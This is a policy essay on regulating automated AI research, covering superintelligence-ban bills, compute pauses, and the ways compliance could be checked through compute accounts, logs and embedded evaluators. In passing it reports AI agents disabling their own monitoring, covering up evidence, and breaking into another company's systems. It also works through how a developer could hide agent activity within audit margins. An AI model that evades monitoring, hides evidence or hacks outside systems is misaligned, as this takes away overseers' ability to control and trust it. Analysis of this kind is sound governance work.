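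A restriction on research would stop Northmere's closed loop, but it would also stop a university professor from publishing a more efficient way to train a model, even if she had never used an agent. If countries complied and could verify that others did, MIRI's agreement would probably do more than any other proposal to prevent an intelligence explosion. It would also place a heavier burden than any other proposal on people with no connection to frontier developers.

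### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In March 2026 U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. The bill would have slowed the growth of computing power but left companies free to automate research on the chips they already had. On 3 September he proposed a ban on superintelligence. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), he was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

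Sanders introduced the bill in the Senate on 23 September, and Representative Casar introduced it in the House the next day. The Senate referred it to the commerce committee and the House to the oversight committee, as The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports. Like other bills in this Congress, it will lapse in early January 2027.

The bill combines two bans with a temporary pause. One ban covers superintelligence, in the sense discussed earlier. The other covers any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which the bill defines as a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion article in a libertarian magazine, quotes the first as the "capacity to automate or greatly accelerate the process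 of artificial intelligence research and development".

This clause covers automated research much more directly than the phrase about a system modifying its own functions. The quoted text also resolves the difference between the two news accounts described earlier. It would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one listed trait, rather than treat the trait only as a warning sign. *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, a report from the Hong Kong news site HK01, includes evading shutdown commands, unauthorised cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement (RSI) among the traits. However, the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it.

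The ban on deployment explicitly includes internal deployment, which none of the laws described earlier clearly restrict, so a developer could not avoid the rule by keeping a research model to itself. The word "possess" extends the ban further, since a company that already had such a model would have to delete it or remove the ability. According to the sponsors' press release, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate, a new federal department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Removing the ability to do AI research would be very difficult because it draws on programming, mathematics and statistics, and a model without it would probably lose much of what customers pay for.

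Reason argues that the clause covers today's models, citing the statement in the same press release that AI models "can automate research to build smarter AI". But a press release is weak evidence of what a statute means. A court could read "automate the process" as automating any substantial part of it, which would cover every leading model, or as automating all of it, which would cover no current model, since Anthropic rates none of its research as fully autonomous.

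The phrase "greatly accelerate" is no clearer. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the rough doubling that METR found at Anthropic qualifies. A company would want to know this before training a model, because a violation could lead to a prison sentence.

### What the pause would stop

The bill would pause training, modifying or fine-tuning systems above 10^25 FLOP as soon as it became law. Developers also could not deploy such a system unless it was already public. Casar has emphasised that the bill would not pause all AI, and he told reporters that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call.

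The figure of 10^25 is low by current standards. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. GPT-4 could write short pieces of code but could not carry out a research project. Northmere's 110,000 chips, at the speed used earlier, could repeat that training run in about five days:

2 × 10^25 / (110,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 450,000 seconds

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the threshold. That breadth is less of a flaw in a general pause than in a rule on automated research, because the sponsors want to stop all frontier development while the government prepares. But the proposal would rely almost entirely on its ban on precursor traits to control closed loops on smaller models.

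The pause would end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had established the required safety rules. Few government departments are ever fully staffed, and a president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty or shorten it by declaring the department complete with a small staff. Setting up a new agency also takes time. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, the bureau opened a year later, and the Senate did not confirm its first director until July 2013. A pause of one to three years seems a reasonable guess, even with a cooperative president.

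Stan reports that after the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Companies would submit plans before development and get final approval before public release. This licensing system would have the problems of expertise and delay described in the previous section. The bans on superintelligence and on precursor traits would remain.

The penalties are far heavier than those in the other AI bills described so far. An individual could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Employees who do not make decisions would instead be banned from the AI industry for ten years. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", as the bill's summary calls it. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, a court could force the company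 to dissolve, cancel its charter and permanently stop doing business.

Dissolution is a far more severe penalty than the minimum fines under S. 2938, which a developer with $20 billion in revenue could treat as a cost of business. But a government might hesitate to dissolve a company over one forbidden experiment if hospitals, banks and the army depended on its models. Smaller penalties for smaller violations would probably deter more, because officials would be willing to impose them.

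The prison sentences apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, a person is reckless, roughly, if she knows of a serious and unjustified risk and ignores it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have committed to monitoring for models that can automate AI research. A manager who saw a high score on a test for this ability and continued the work would be in serious legal danger, while one who had never run the test could more easily claim that he did not know of the risk. A ban with these penalties therefore needs a separate duty to test, because it would otherwise give companies a reason to avoid testing.

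### Khanna's plan, a narrower bill and a British one

Representative Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would impose the two prohibitions described earlier until federal safeguards existed and an agency had approved the activity. Khanna had not yet introduced the bill when Stan reported on it on 29 September.

Khanna's ban would probably last longer than a simple pause because it would end only once the safeguards existed and the agency had then approved particular work. An official would eventually have to decide what evidence would show that a self-improving system was safe enough, which a permanent ban would not require.

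The rest of the plan would create ways to answer that question. The agency would license the training and deployment of models, write standards for isolated test environments and kill switches, and regulate the advanced chips that developers use. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory and report directly to the agency. Companies would also need extensive liability insurance before they released a model. Insurers would have their own reason to ask how much of the research was done by agents, although no insurer has any data on how often automated research goes wrong.

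The criminal penalties in Khanna's plan are narrower than those in the Sanders-Casar bill. They would apply to employees who disabled safeguards, kill switches, logs or containment systems, and to people who knowingly deployed an unauthorised system. These are specific acts that leave records. An engineer could know in advance that turning off the logs was a crime, but might not know whether a model "could lead to" superintelligence.

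The agency would focus on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. The list omits Meta, although Sanders's office cited an incident in which a Meta model hacked another company after a mistake in setting up a test. A statute that named companies would soon be out of date, so a general criterion such as SB 53's would work better.

Casar now also wants a narrower bill than his own. On 6 November, a day after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, he posted "Ban RSI" on X. Soon afterwards he told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on RSI would be an important priority in the new Congress and might attract Republicans. He said that "we cannot just allow RSI to go unabated" until there was better control, which suggests that he wants a temporary ban.

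Asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the existing bill, but the bill does not define recursive self-improvement (RSI). Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* describes RSI as AI models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input. If a skinny bill used that definition, a company could escape it by adding a little human input. The clause on precursor traits, by contrast, is too broad. A skinny bill could avoid both problems by borrowing from the Beijing statement and requiring substantial human assistance in creating any new model, with a regulator deciding what counts as substantial.

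The United Kingdom also has a bill, which would ban superintelligent AI, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 8 September 2026). A British law would matter in practice because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But like the October 2025 statement, a ban on the product alone would leave the company free to automate its research there.

### The argument for prohibition

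The main argument for a ban is that its harm is easier to reverse than the harm from an intelligence explosion. A legislature can repeal a ban on automated research if the danger turns out to be small, and the benefits of faster research would then arrive some years late. If it allows the research and a misaligned system takes control of its own development, there may be no chance to correct the mistake. On this view, a ban can make sense even if catastrophe is fairly unlikely.

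A mistaken pause is easier to reverse than a mistaken decision to proceed, but some of its harm would be permanent. People whom earlier medical advances would have cured would not get those years back. A long pause can also make restarting more dangerous. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled each year during a two-year pause, developers would have four times as many when it ended, and millions more automated researchers could start work at once. Companies that could not train large models would buy fewer chips, which would reduce this effect, but they would still need chips to serve customers.

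Supporters also argue that nobody knows how to automate AI research safely, since developers cannot yet verify a model's goals. Sanders called for a ban on systems "that humanity cannot fully control" in his Senate office's announcement. If no method for achieving full control exists, a licence that requires it amounts to a ban, and a legislature might as well pass an explicit one.

Some people in the industry agree. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who supported the bill because he thought superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. The bill's sponsors chose whom to quote, so these statements are weak evidence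 of how common such views are among the two men's colleagues.

Whether a ban would reduce the risk depends largely on what safety research needs. If it mainly needs human time, for example to develop the theory of how models form goals, a ten-year ban would allow ten more years of work before the dangerous period. If it mainly needs access to the most capable models, or the labour of automated researchers, those ten years might achieve much less. Researchers disagree about which it needs, and this disagreement probably explains their attitudes to a ban better than their estimates of the danger do.

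A ban might also be simpler to enforce than a licence. An official would only have to decide whether Northmere was doing the forbidden work, not whether its safeguards were good enough. Employees could more easily recognise and report a violation. No company would lose by holding back, because its American competitors would be under the same rule. Casar says that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk.

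This argument is strongest for the pause, because a limit on computing power is easy to check. It is weaker for a ban on self-improvement, because someone still has to decide how much human assistance is enough to fall outside the ban. It is weakest for a ban on models capable of automating research, because a regulator would have to identify them with the same difficult tests that a licensing system requires.

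### Objections and replies

Reason objects that the Sanders-Casar bill would punish people for what a system could do rather than for any harm it had done. The law already makes it a crime to possess nuclear material without permission, even if the owner never builds a bomb, and the bill's sponsors make this comparison themselves. But the capacity to accelerate AI research is harder to detect than uranium, which an inspector can identify with an instrument, and a system's owners may not know it has that capacity.

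The natural remedy is a narrower law. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". A broad ban also fits badly with the Institute for Progress's plan to specify in advance which automated research is too risky, because the ban would treat an agent that tidies up code the same as one that redesigns its successor's training. But under a narrower law, officials would have to predict which research will turn out to be dangerous, and supporters of a broad ban doubt that anyone can.

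A ban could also stop work that makes AI safer. Safety researchers often fine-tune models, for example to make one that deliberately deceives people and test whether monitors catch it. Under the pause, they could not do this with any model above 10^25 FLOP. A developer that found a dangerous flaw in a model in public use might not be allowed to fix it with further training. Agents could also help with safety research, but a ban on automated AI research would prohibit this unless the law made an exception.

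Legislators could write an exception for safety research, but the same experiment often improves both safety and capabilities. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and also more useful as a researcher. The AI Futures Project's publication requirement, described earlier, would make companies less tempted to disguise ordinary research as safety research. Researchers could also keep studying existing models without changing them and running experiments on smaller ones. An exception for repairs to released models seems easy to justify.

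Foreign competition is probably the objection with the most political weight. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was well ahead of China. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up, and a pause that lasted until a new department was fully staffed could easily take that long. A permanent ban in one country would eventually leave the research to other countries.

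The sponsors want to make the ban international. The bill would direct the government to seek agreements with other countries and to use export controls on those that continued the banned work. Khanna's plan includes similar measures. Casar says the United States should not wait for such an agreement before acting, although some people in the industry have asked it to. An American ban might make an agreement easier to reach, because China would have less reason to suspect a trick. It might also remove China's reason to make concessions, since China would already have what it wanted. A ban that took effect only when China adopted the same one would avoid this risk but would do nothing in the meantime.

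Trump's remark depends on the winner of the race staying in charge of the superintelligence it builds, which supporters of a ban dispute. If nobody can control a superintelligence, a country would gain nothing by building one first, and a unilateral ban would at least remove the most advanced competitor from the race. The same ban would be a serious strategic mistake if control is possible.

A ban could also encourage secrecy and leave the government knowing less about automated research than before. If automating research could lead to prison, lawyers at Anthropic and OpenAI would advise the companies to stop publishing figures on it, because prosecutors could use them as evidence. Companies might also keep fewer records. A law could prevent figures submitted in confidence from being used in a criminal case, and whistleblowers could supply some of the missing information. Introducing reporting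 duties before a ban would also help, because officials would then have a baseline and staff who knew how to interpret it.

Governments might be the hardest to restrain. Dean Ball criticised the October 2025 statement, arguing that nobody can prove superintelligence safe without building something close to it. A ban that ends only with such proof therefore needs an institution that is allowed to build it, most likely a government or a group of governments. Ball feared that this would give a monopoly on the world's most powerful technology to the actors best placed to abuse it. The Sanders-Casar ban on superintelligence avoids the problem because it is permanent, but Khanna's does not, because his agency would eventually approve some self-improving systems. One reply to Ball is that safety evidence could be built up in small steps from weaker systems, as drug trials start with low doses. That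 works only if a system's behaviour changes gradually as it becomes more capable, which is uncertain.

The White House opposes all of these proposals. Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing, which would be far less restrictive than a ban. In his speech to the United Nations, Trump promised to encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". He may have been talking about AI in general, because in the same speech he said he had ordered his administration to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November, but Trump could veto a ban, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override him.

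## Checking compliance

Every rule described so far, from a quarterly report to a ban, works only if someone can find out what a developer's agents are doing. A large training run is fairly easy to notice because it keeps thousands of closely linked chips busy for weeks and the company has to plan it well in advance. Automated research is much harder to notice because much of it is running existing models. Each copy of a model needs only a small group of chips, the same kind used to serve customers, so a company can spread thousands of copies over several data centres. Agents also change the same code as the engineers and may act through the engineers' accounts.

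In August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic at any one time, according to company figures that Pistillo and colleagues cite. Someone watching the data centres from outside would have had trouble telling the agents' activity apart from customer traffic. Chan and colleagues point out that most of the evidence is inside the companies. To get it, an outsider needs the company's cooperation, a legal right to enter, or an employee willing to talk.

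### Accounts of computing power

An account of computing power records how a company divides its chip-hours among training, experiments, research agents and customers. It can show a shift toward agents even if nobody has rated how automated each task is. The company has to supply the figures, and if it rents its chips, a cloud provider may have to confirm them.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants companies to publish such a breakdown, along with the ratio of computing power used for AI-designed experiments to that used for human-designed ones. Publication would be voluntary. Companies may well decline, since Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists computing power among the subjects too commercially sensitive to share publicly. There is also little experience of checking these accounts, since METR's November assessment left out the planned check on Anthropic's computing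 power for safety.

A rule that requires companies to report the shares of chip-hours they spend on training, experiments and agents' work would have to define those categories. If an agent starts an experiment, the chip-hours could count as either experiments or agents' work. A training job can also consist largely of running a model, because developers now train models partly by having them attempt tasks and learn from the results. Without common definitions, two honest companies could report very different shares for the same research.

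### Testing a reported share of 20%

A hypothetical developer, Calder, runs 100,000 chips nonstop for a 30-day month, which gives 72 million chip-hours. Calder reports that 35% went to training, 15% to experiments, 30% to customers and 20%, or 14.4 million chip-hours, to research agents.

Several records should agree with this report. Purchase records and electricity meter readings should be consistent with 100,000 busy chips. Customers' bills should be consistent with the 21.6 million chip-hours that Calder says it used to serve customers. The records of the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, should show who started each job and why. If a chip produces 500,000 tokens an hour, the transcripts of the agents' work should total about 7.2 trillion tokens.

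None of these records is exact. The table shows how much agent activity an inspector could miss with checks as precise as assumed here.

| What the inspector checks | Record used | Assumed precision | Agent chip-hours that could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total use of chips | Purchase records and electricity meter | Within 5% | 3.6 million |
| Use by customers | Bills for 10.8 trillion tokens | Chips may be up to 15% faster than stated | 2.8 million |
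| Training and experiments | Scheduler records for 100 random chip-hours | 95% chance of finding a false label if 3% are false | 1.1 million |
| All three | | | 7.5 million |

Chips draw different amounts of power for different jobs, so even an accurate meter gives only a rough count of busy chips. The bills also give only a rough estimate of how many chip-hours customers used. At 500,000 tokens per chip-hour, customers used 21.6 million chip-hours, but if Calder's chips were 15% faster, they used only 18.8 million, and agents could have used the other 2.8 million. The check on training and experiments depends on the inspector recognising false labels.

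If Calder used the whole margin, its agents would have had 21.9 million chip-hours out of a true total of 75.6 million, or 29% rather than 20%. An honest company's errors would partly cancel out, but a company with something to hide would make them all err in the same direction.

Chan and colleagues estimate that an agent produces 500,000 tokens in a working day, which makes each of Calder's chip-hours equal to one agent workday. At that rate, the unnoticed chip-hours would supply 250,000 extra agents every day of the month. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project, which used 130 billion tokens, would have needed only 260,000 chip-hours, or 0.4% of Calder's reported total, so accounts of this kind cannot reveal a single project, however important it is.

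They are better at detecting a large change. If the true share rose to 40%, Calder would have to report at least 32% to stay within the same margin. But a regulator enforcing a 25% cap would have to investigate any report above about 16%. Checking 1,000 random chip-hours instead of 100 would reduce the total margin only from 7.5 million to 6.5 million, because most of it comes from the count of chips and the speed at which they serve customers. Letting an inspector test that speed on Calder's own machines would reduce the margin much more.

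### What the logs leave out

Activity logs can show things that a record of computing power can't, such as whether an agent chose its own experiment and whether anyone approved the result. They are probably the best evidence of a closed loop. The company has to keep the logs, hand them over, and mark which actions under an engineer's account were an agent's.

Monitoring is currently incomplete. Pistillo and colleagues note that OpenAI monitors its frontier models in only "most" of the settings where it uses them. OpenAI's agents have launched copies of themselves with the monitoring disabled, and Anthropic acknowledges that there are simple ways to disable its monitoring. In October 2026, METR argued that companies should treat the tools that record agents' activity as critical to security, because AI systems have begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

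One partial remedy is to store a copy of the logs where neither the agents nor the research staff can change it. A company could also send the regulator a digital fingerprint of each day's log, a short code calculated from the whole file. If anyone later altered the log, the code would no longer match, so the regulator could detect the change without having held the company's secrets. A fingerprint can't reveal that an entry was false or missing when the system first wrote the log, so inspectors would still need to compare logs with other records and with what people at the company say.

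### Evaluators who work inside the company

An embedded evaluator can ask why a log has a gap, or why the scheduler's record of a job differs from the account of the engineer who ran it. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed such evaluators as the first of three steps toward slowing AI progress. Every frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they could check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, though Amodei warns that some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei considers the evaluators the key to verifying any commitment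 about pace.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that by mid-October, six METR employees had company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require them to remove information only in narrow categories it defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

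These terms are stricter than those of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic could remove anything not already public. ETV Bharat quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the assessment began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it. The heavy redactions in November are therefore not evidence that the new terms have failed.

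The new terms have a gap that matters for automated research. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that staff may talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. A limit on self-improvement would cover agents' work on improving an architecture. An evaluator could see that agents had worked on the architecture but might not learn how much they had changed it.

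Six people also can't see very much, since dividing Anthropic's 30,000 agents among them would leave each responsible for 5,000. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs calls the arrangement a pilot and expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with documents. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, but Krell notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Chan and colleagues mention bank supervisors and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as models. Unlike METR, which is at Anthropic by invitation, those inspectors have a legal right to be there.

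OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the idea in September and said his company would adopt it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A month later, UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* still described access at OpenAI as a promise. The White House Accord also commits its signatories to outside evaluation, though this commitment is not legally binding.

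In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would require embedded evaluators and set "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement (RSI). A speed limit would make the evaluators' job harder, because a company close to the limit would have a reason to dispute their measurements.

### Visiting auditors and whistleblowers

An auditor who visits for a few weeks sees less than an embedded evaluator but can examine several companies by the same method. Anthropic already gives outside reviewers one of three levels of access. At the lowest, organisations such as SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Reviewers at the middle level get more information and can publish without permission. A regulator could hardly rely on findings that the company can suppress, so only the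 upper two levels would be of much use for checking compliance.

Even a well-informed audit can depend on the company's honesty. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, so the reviewers could see what the public would not. Reviewers with this access can check whether a company's conclusions follow from its evidence, but they can't confirm that the evidence is complete unless they may also choose records for themselves.

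Whistleblowers can provide information without the company's cooperation. An engineer may know that managers approve agents' proposals without reading them, or that a category in the accounts is misleading, and measuring electricity use would reveal neither fact. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would strengthen protection for people who report security weaknesses, violations of law or dangers to the public. IFP supports the bill. California's existing protections, described earlier, exclude many of the engineers who would know most.

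It is hard to judge how reliable whistleblowers would be, because heavy automation is mostly legal today and they have little wrongdoing to report. If companies had a duty to disclose, employees could report false figures. But automation also reduces the number of witnesses. If 50 engineers work on a line of research, any of them can report a violation, whereas a fully automated project might have two supervisors who both depend on its success. Whistleblowers are therefore likely to be most useful while a company is handing work over to AI and least useful once it has finished.

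### Tools for monitoring chips and data centres

Better technical tools could reduce this dependence on people. The July letter "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to help develop them. Its first 1,134 signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter states that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", as quoted by Fortune (2026). It asks for mechanisms that governments could use later and does not call for a slowdown now, as thezvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

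The letter doesn't specify the tools. IFP describes four kinds:

- Meters in a data centre would record things such as power draw, from which an inspector could infer what type of work the chips were doing.
- Secure hardware in the chips would support claims about how a company had used them without revealing the work itself.
- Automated spot checks would run a small sample of a data centre's jobs again and compare the results with what the company had reported.
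- An AI inspector would examine confidential records, give a minimal answer such as "the agreement was not breached", and then have its memory erased.

Meters are the simplest to install but probably the least useful for detecting automated research. They might distinguish training a model from running one, but customers' requests and research agents both involve running a model. Spot checks, in which a checker reruns a job, would be better because they show what the model was asked to do. But the company would have to preserve each job exactly, and the checker would still have to decide whether a coding task was for a customer or for the company's next model.

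IFP considers none of these technologies mature and estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on them. It proposes an AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by the federal AI centre and industry, which would set goals, fund technical teams and lend them hardware. A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a suitable test cluster might cost tens of millions.

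The plan includes a competition in which each team would receive a small cluster, run real AI work on it and enter into mock agreements with the other teams about how to use it. Teams could win prizes for breaking an agreement without being caught and for proving that another team had broken one. This would give governments a measured rate of undetected violations, which they lack now. The consortium would then coordinate the construction of a data centre where outsiders could verify the work.

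This is unlikely to be ready soon, and IFP accepts that governments may want an agreement before the tools exist. Intelligence agencies would then have to do much of the checking, using satellite images, infrared sensors and records of chip sales. These methods can find a large data centre but reveal little about what the models inside are doing. For rules within one country, IFP thinks the threat of legal action may be enough without new technology. That seems right for large violations, since a government can demand records and question staff under oath.

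### What the United States and China would need to see

A government can't question another country's engineers under oath. To trust a shared limit on automated research, the United States and China would each need to know how many AI chips the other controlled and what those chips were being used for. Limits on the size of training runs, as in MIRI's draft agreement, would be easier to verify than limits on agents.

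The United States would have to count chips made in China, chips smuggled into China and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. IFP cites a White House claim that the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a cloud service to train its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips in Thailand. An inspector who visited every data centre in China would have missed those chips. An honest Chinese count would also expose chips obtained in breach of American export controls, so China has a reason not to provide one.

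China would need a much more precise check on the United States than the United States would need on China. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China. At Calder, about a tenth of the true total of chip-hours could go unnoticed. An error of that size across the United States would equal about all of China's computing power, while the same error in China would equal only about a hundredth of the United States' computing power.

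Both counts would also become less useful over time. IFP reports that training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year, so a hidden stock of chips that was too small to matter when the agreement began could matter a year later.

Neither government is likely to let the other's inspectors read its companies' logs. An AI inspector could read them and report only whether a violation had occurred, but both sides would have to trust the system, and developers can't yet verify any model's goals. IFP points out that the United States and the Soviet Union verified nuclear agreements during the Cold War without trusting each other. This suggests that political distrust need not prevent verification, but the technical problem may be harder for AI because the chips that run research agents also run ordinary business tasks.

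The American and Chinese governments opened a dialogue on AI risks in September 2026. IFP recommends using it to develop shared guidelines for automated research and to discuss which verification methods each side would accept and whether the two countries or a third party would do the checking. IFP cites as a precedent the 2024 Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which American and Chinese companies signed at a summit in Seoul. Those commitments were promises by companies and did not involve inspections between the two states.

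The clearest result so far is a plan for a hotline to report AI incidents. In his November essay, Amodei praised the White House for taking steps to set one up and encourage further cooperation. A hotline could keep either side from mistaking an escaped agent for a deliberate attack, but each side would decide what to report, and the hotline wouldn't let either see the other's research. There is no public sign that the dialogue had produced a limit on automated research, or a way to verify one, by December 2026.

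## Which policy groups work on the issue and why they were few

The field seems small. IFP estimates that barely 50 people work on verification technology, and it calls AI research automation and its risks "understudied". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* says people broadly agree that recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a serious security risk, but there is "no consensus" on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause.

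Few policy groups worked on the issue in 2024, and this was still mostly true in 2025. By December 2026, it was no longer true of proposals for disclosure.

### Who had published what

The table gives the year each group or team of authors first published a given kind of work on automated AI research. It leaves out governments, legislators and developers, and is probably incomplete.

| Year | Analysis or measurement | Disclosure to governments | Restrictions |
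|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | METR (November) | No clear example | International Dialogues on AI Safety (March), ControlAI |
| 2025 | Apollo Research | Clymer and colleagues (April) | Future of Life Institute (March), Machine Intelligence Research Institute (November) |
| 2026 | Kwon and Casper (January), Epoch AI (June), Institute for Security and Technology | Chan and colleagues (March), IFP (August), Apollo Research (November) | AI Futures Project (August), Bodkin and colleagues |

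METR's 2024 entry is a benchmark of AI research tasks. Not counting entries in the analysis column, at least two groups had proposed a rule by the end of 2024, five by the end of 2025 and ten by December 2026. Over the same dates, the number of groups that had asked for disclosure rose from zero to one to four.

Oddly, proposals for bans came before proposals for reports, a much smaller request. The early proposals came almost entirely from specialists in AI risk. More general policy organisations joined later. IFP published its recommendations in August 2026, and in November the Center for American Progress, a large progressive think tank, called for a special committee of Congress on the subject.

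Detailed licensing still seems neglected. ControlAI's scheme leaves out deadlines and appeals. It also predates June 2025, when the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The AI Futures Project calls its nine-month delay tentative. Bodkin and colleagues have worked out a full procedure for comprehension audits, including grades and appeals, but audits would be only one part of a licensing system. None of these proposals settles what evidence a regulator should require before letting agents run research on their own.

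The Institute for Security and Technology wants to fill part of this gap. Its initiative aims to identify actionable risk thresholds, work out how developers should monitor self-modifying systems and when they should raise the alarm, and write guidance on managing the risks. Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive, and Krystal Jackson, its director for AI security, lead the project and plan to write the guidance with developers, evaluators and government safety bodies. Working with developers should give the institute better information than most outsiders have, but it gives the companies a say in where the thresholds are set.

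### Why so few groups worked on it

Researchers, auditors and lawmakers have described several obstacles to work on automated research. Most of them were not explaining why few policy groups worked on the issue, so it is an inference that these obstacles kept groups away.

The best-documented reason so few groups worked on the issue is the lack of data. Chan and colleagues say that most of the evidence is inside the companies, and Anthropic published its index of automation only in September 2026. This probably explains why nobody proposed numerical thresholds earlier, but not why so few groups asked for the figures, since missing data is a reason to ask. Clymer and colleagues asked for reports in April 2025, well before the companies had published much.

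Definitions were also hard, and some researchers in Field, Douglas and Krueger's survey doubted that any red line would work. But the scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 still proposed a ban, leaving open how much human assistance would be enough to avoid it. Difficult definitions therefore better explain the shortage of detailed designs than the shortage of proposals.

The subject also sounded speculative. In the Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, policy and communications adviser Sam Silverman says that a researcher's public warning in September 2026 was the first time most politicians had "actually heard from a researcher". Silverman was describing politicians, but one can infer that a think tank hoping to influence them would have chosen a subject they already took seriously.

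The explanation that policy groups feared losing access to AI companies has some support from people who inspect those companies. Rif Saurous of METR, for example, spoke of "soft pressure" on auditors. Applying this to policy groups is an inference, but it would help explain why bans were proposed first. ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute oppose the companies' central goal and had little access to lose. But they also worry more about superintelligence than most groups do, which would explain their early start just as well. The idea that groups feared for their credibility is also an inference.

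Policy groups also had other priorities. When senators published a roadmap for AI policy in May 2024, the Center for American Progress responded with *Congress Must Go Beyond the AI Roadmap To Truly Protect Americans*, which stressed the need for a federal privacy law. Its statement on a later House report, *CAP Commends Bipartisan Report on Safe Use of Artificial Intelligence*, highlighted privacy, worker protections and discrimination by automated systems. These statements show what the organisation emphasised, but not how it assigned its staff. The idea that funders steered groups towards other issues is conjecture.

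Finally, lawmakers built many rules around public release, as in the EU's AI Act. Groups that comment on bills probably tend to discuss what the bills contain, so they may have paid less attention to internal use. This explanation became weaker in September 2025, when California's SB 53 explicitly covered it.

A shortage of data and a lack of political interest are probably the main reasons so few groups worked on the issue, because both constraints eased in 2026, when the number of groups with a proposal doubled. They eased within months of each other, so the timing can't show which mattered more.

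### What changed in 2026

The change began with measurement. Once Anthropic had published its index, policy groups could cite a company's own numbers.

Two events then made politicians pay attention: the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and the September resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the laboratories were building systems they would not be able to control. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and favours strict rules, thinks these events did more than anything else to build support in Congress.

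Members of both parties reacted quickly. In the week of Coxon's warning, the Florida Republican Anna Paulina Luna proposed a special session of Congress on AI, and the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI. A week later, ten House members, three of them Republicans, urged congressional leaders to take up legislation. Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* reports that they treated the break-in as a turning point. In November, members of both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. One of its three co-chairs was George Whitesides, who sponsored the bill on monitoring self-improving AI.

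Neither event was specifically about automated research, and the break-in led to bills on kill switches and hacking liability as naturally as to bills on research. Automated research gained attention mainly because legislators had become more willing to listen to people worried about it.

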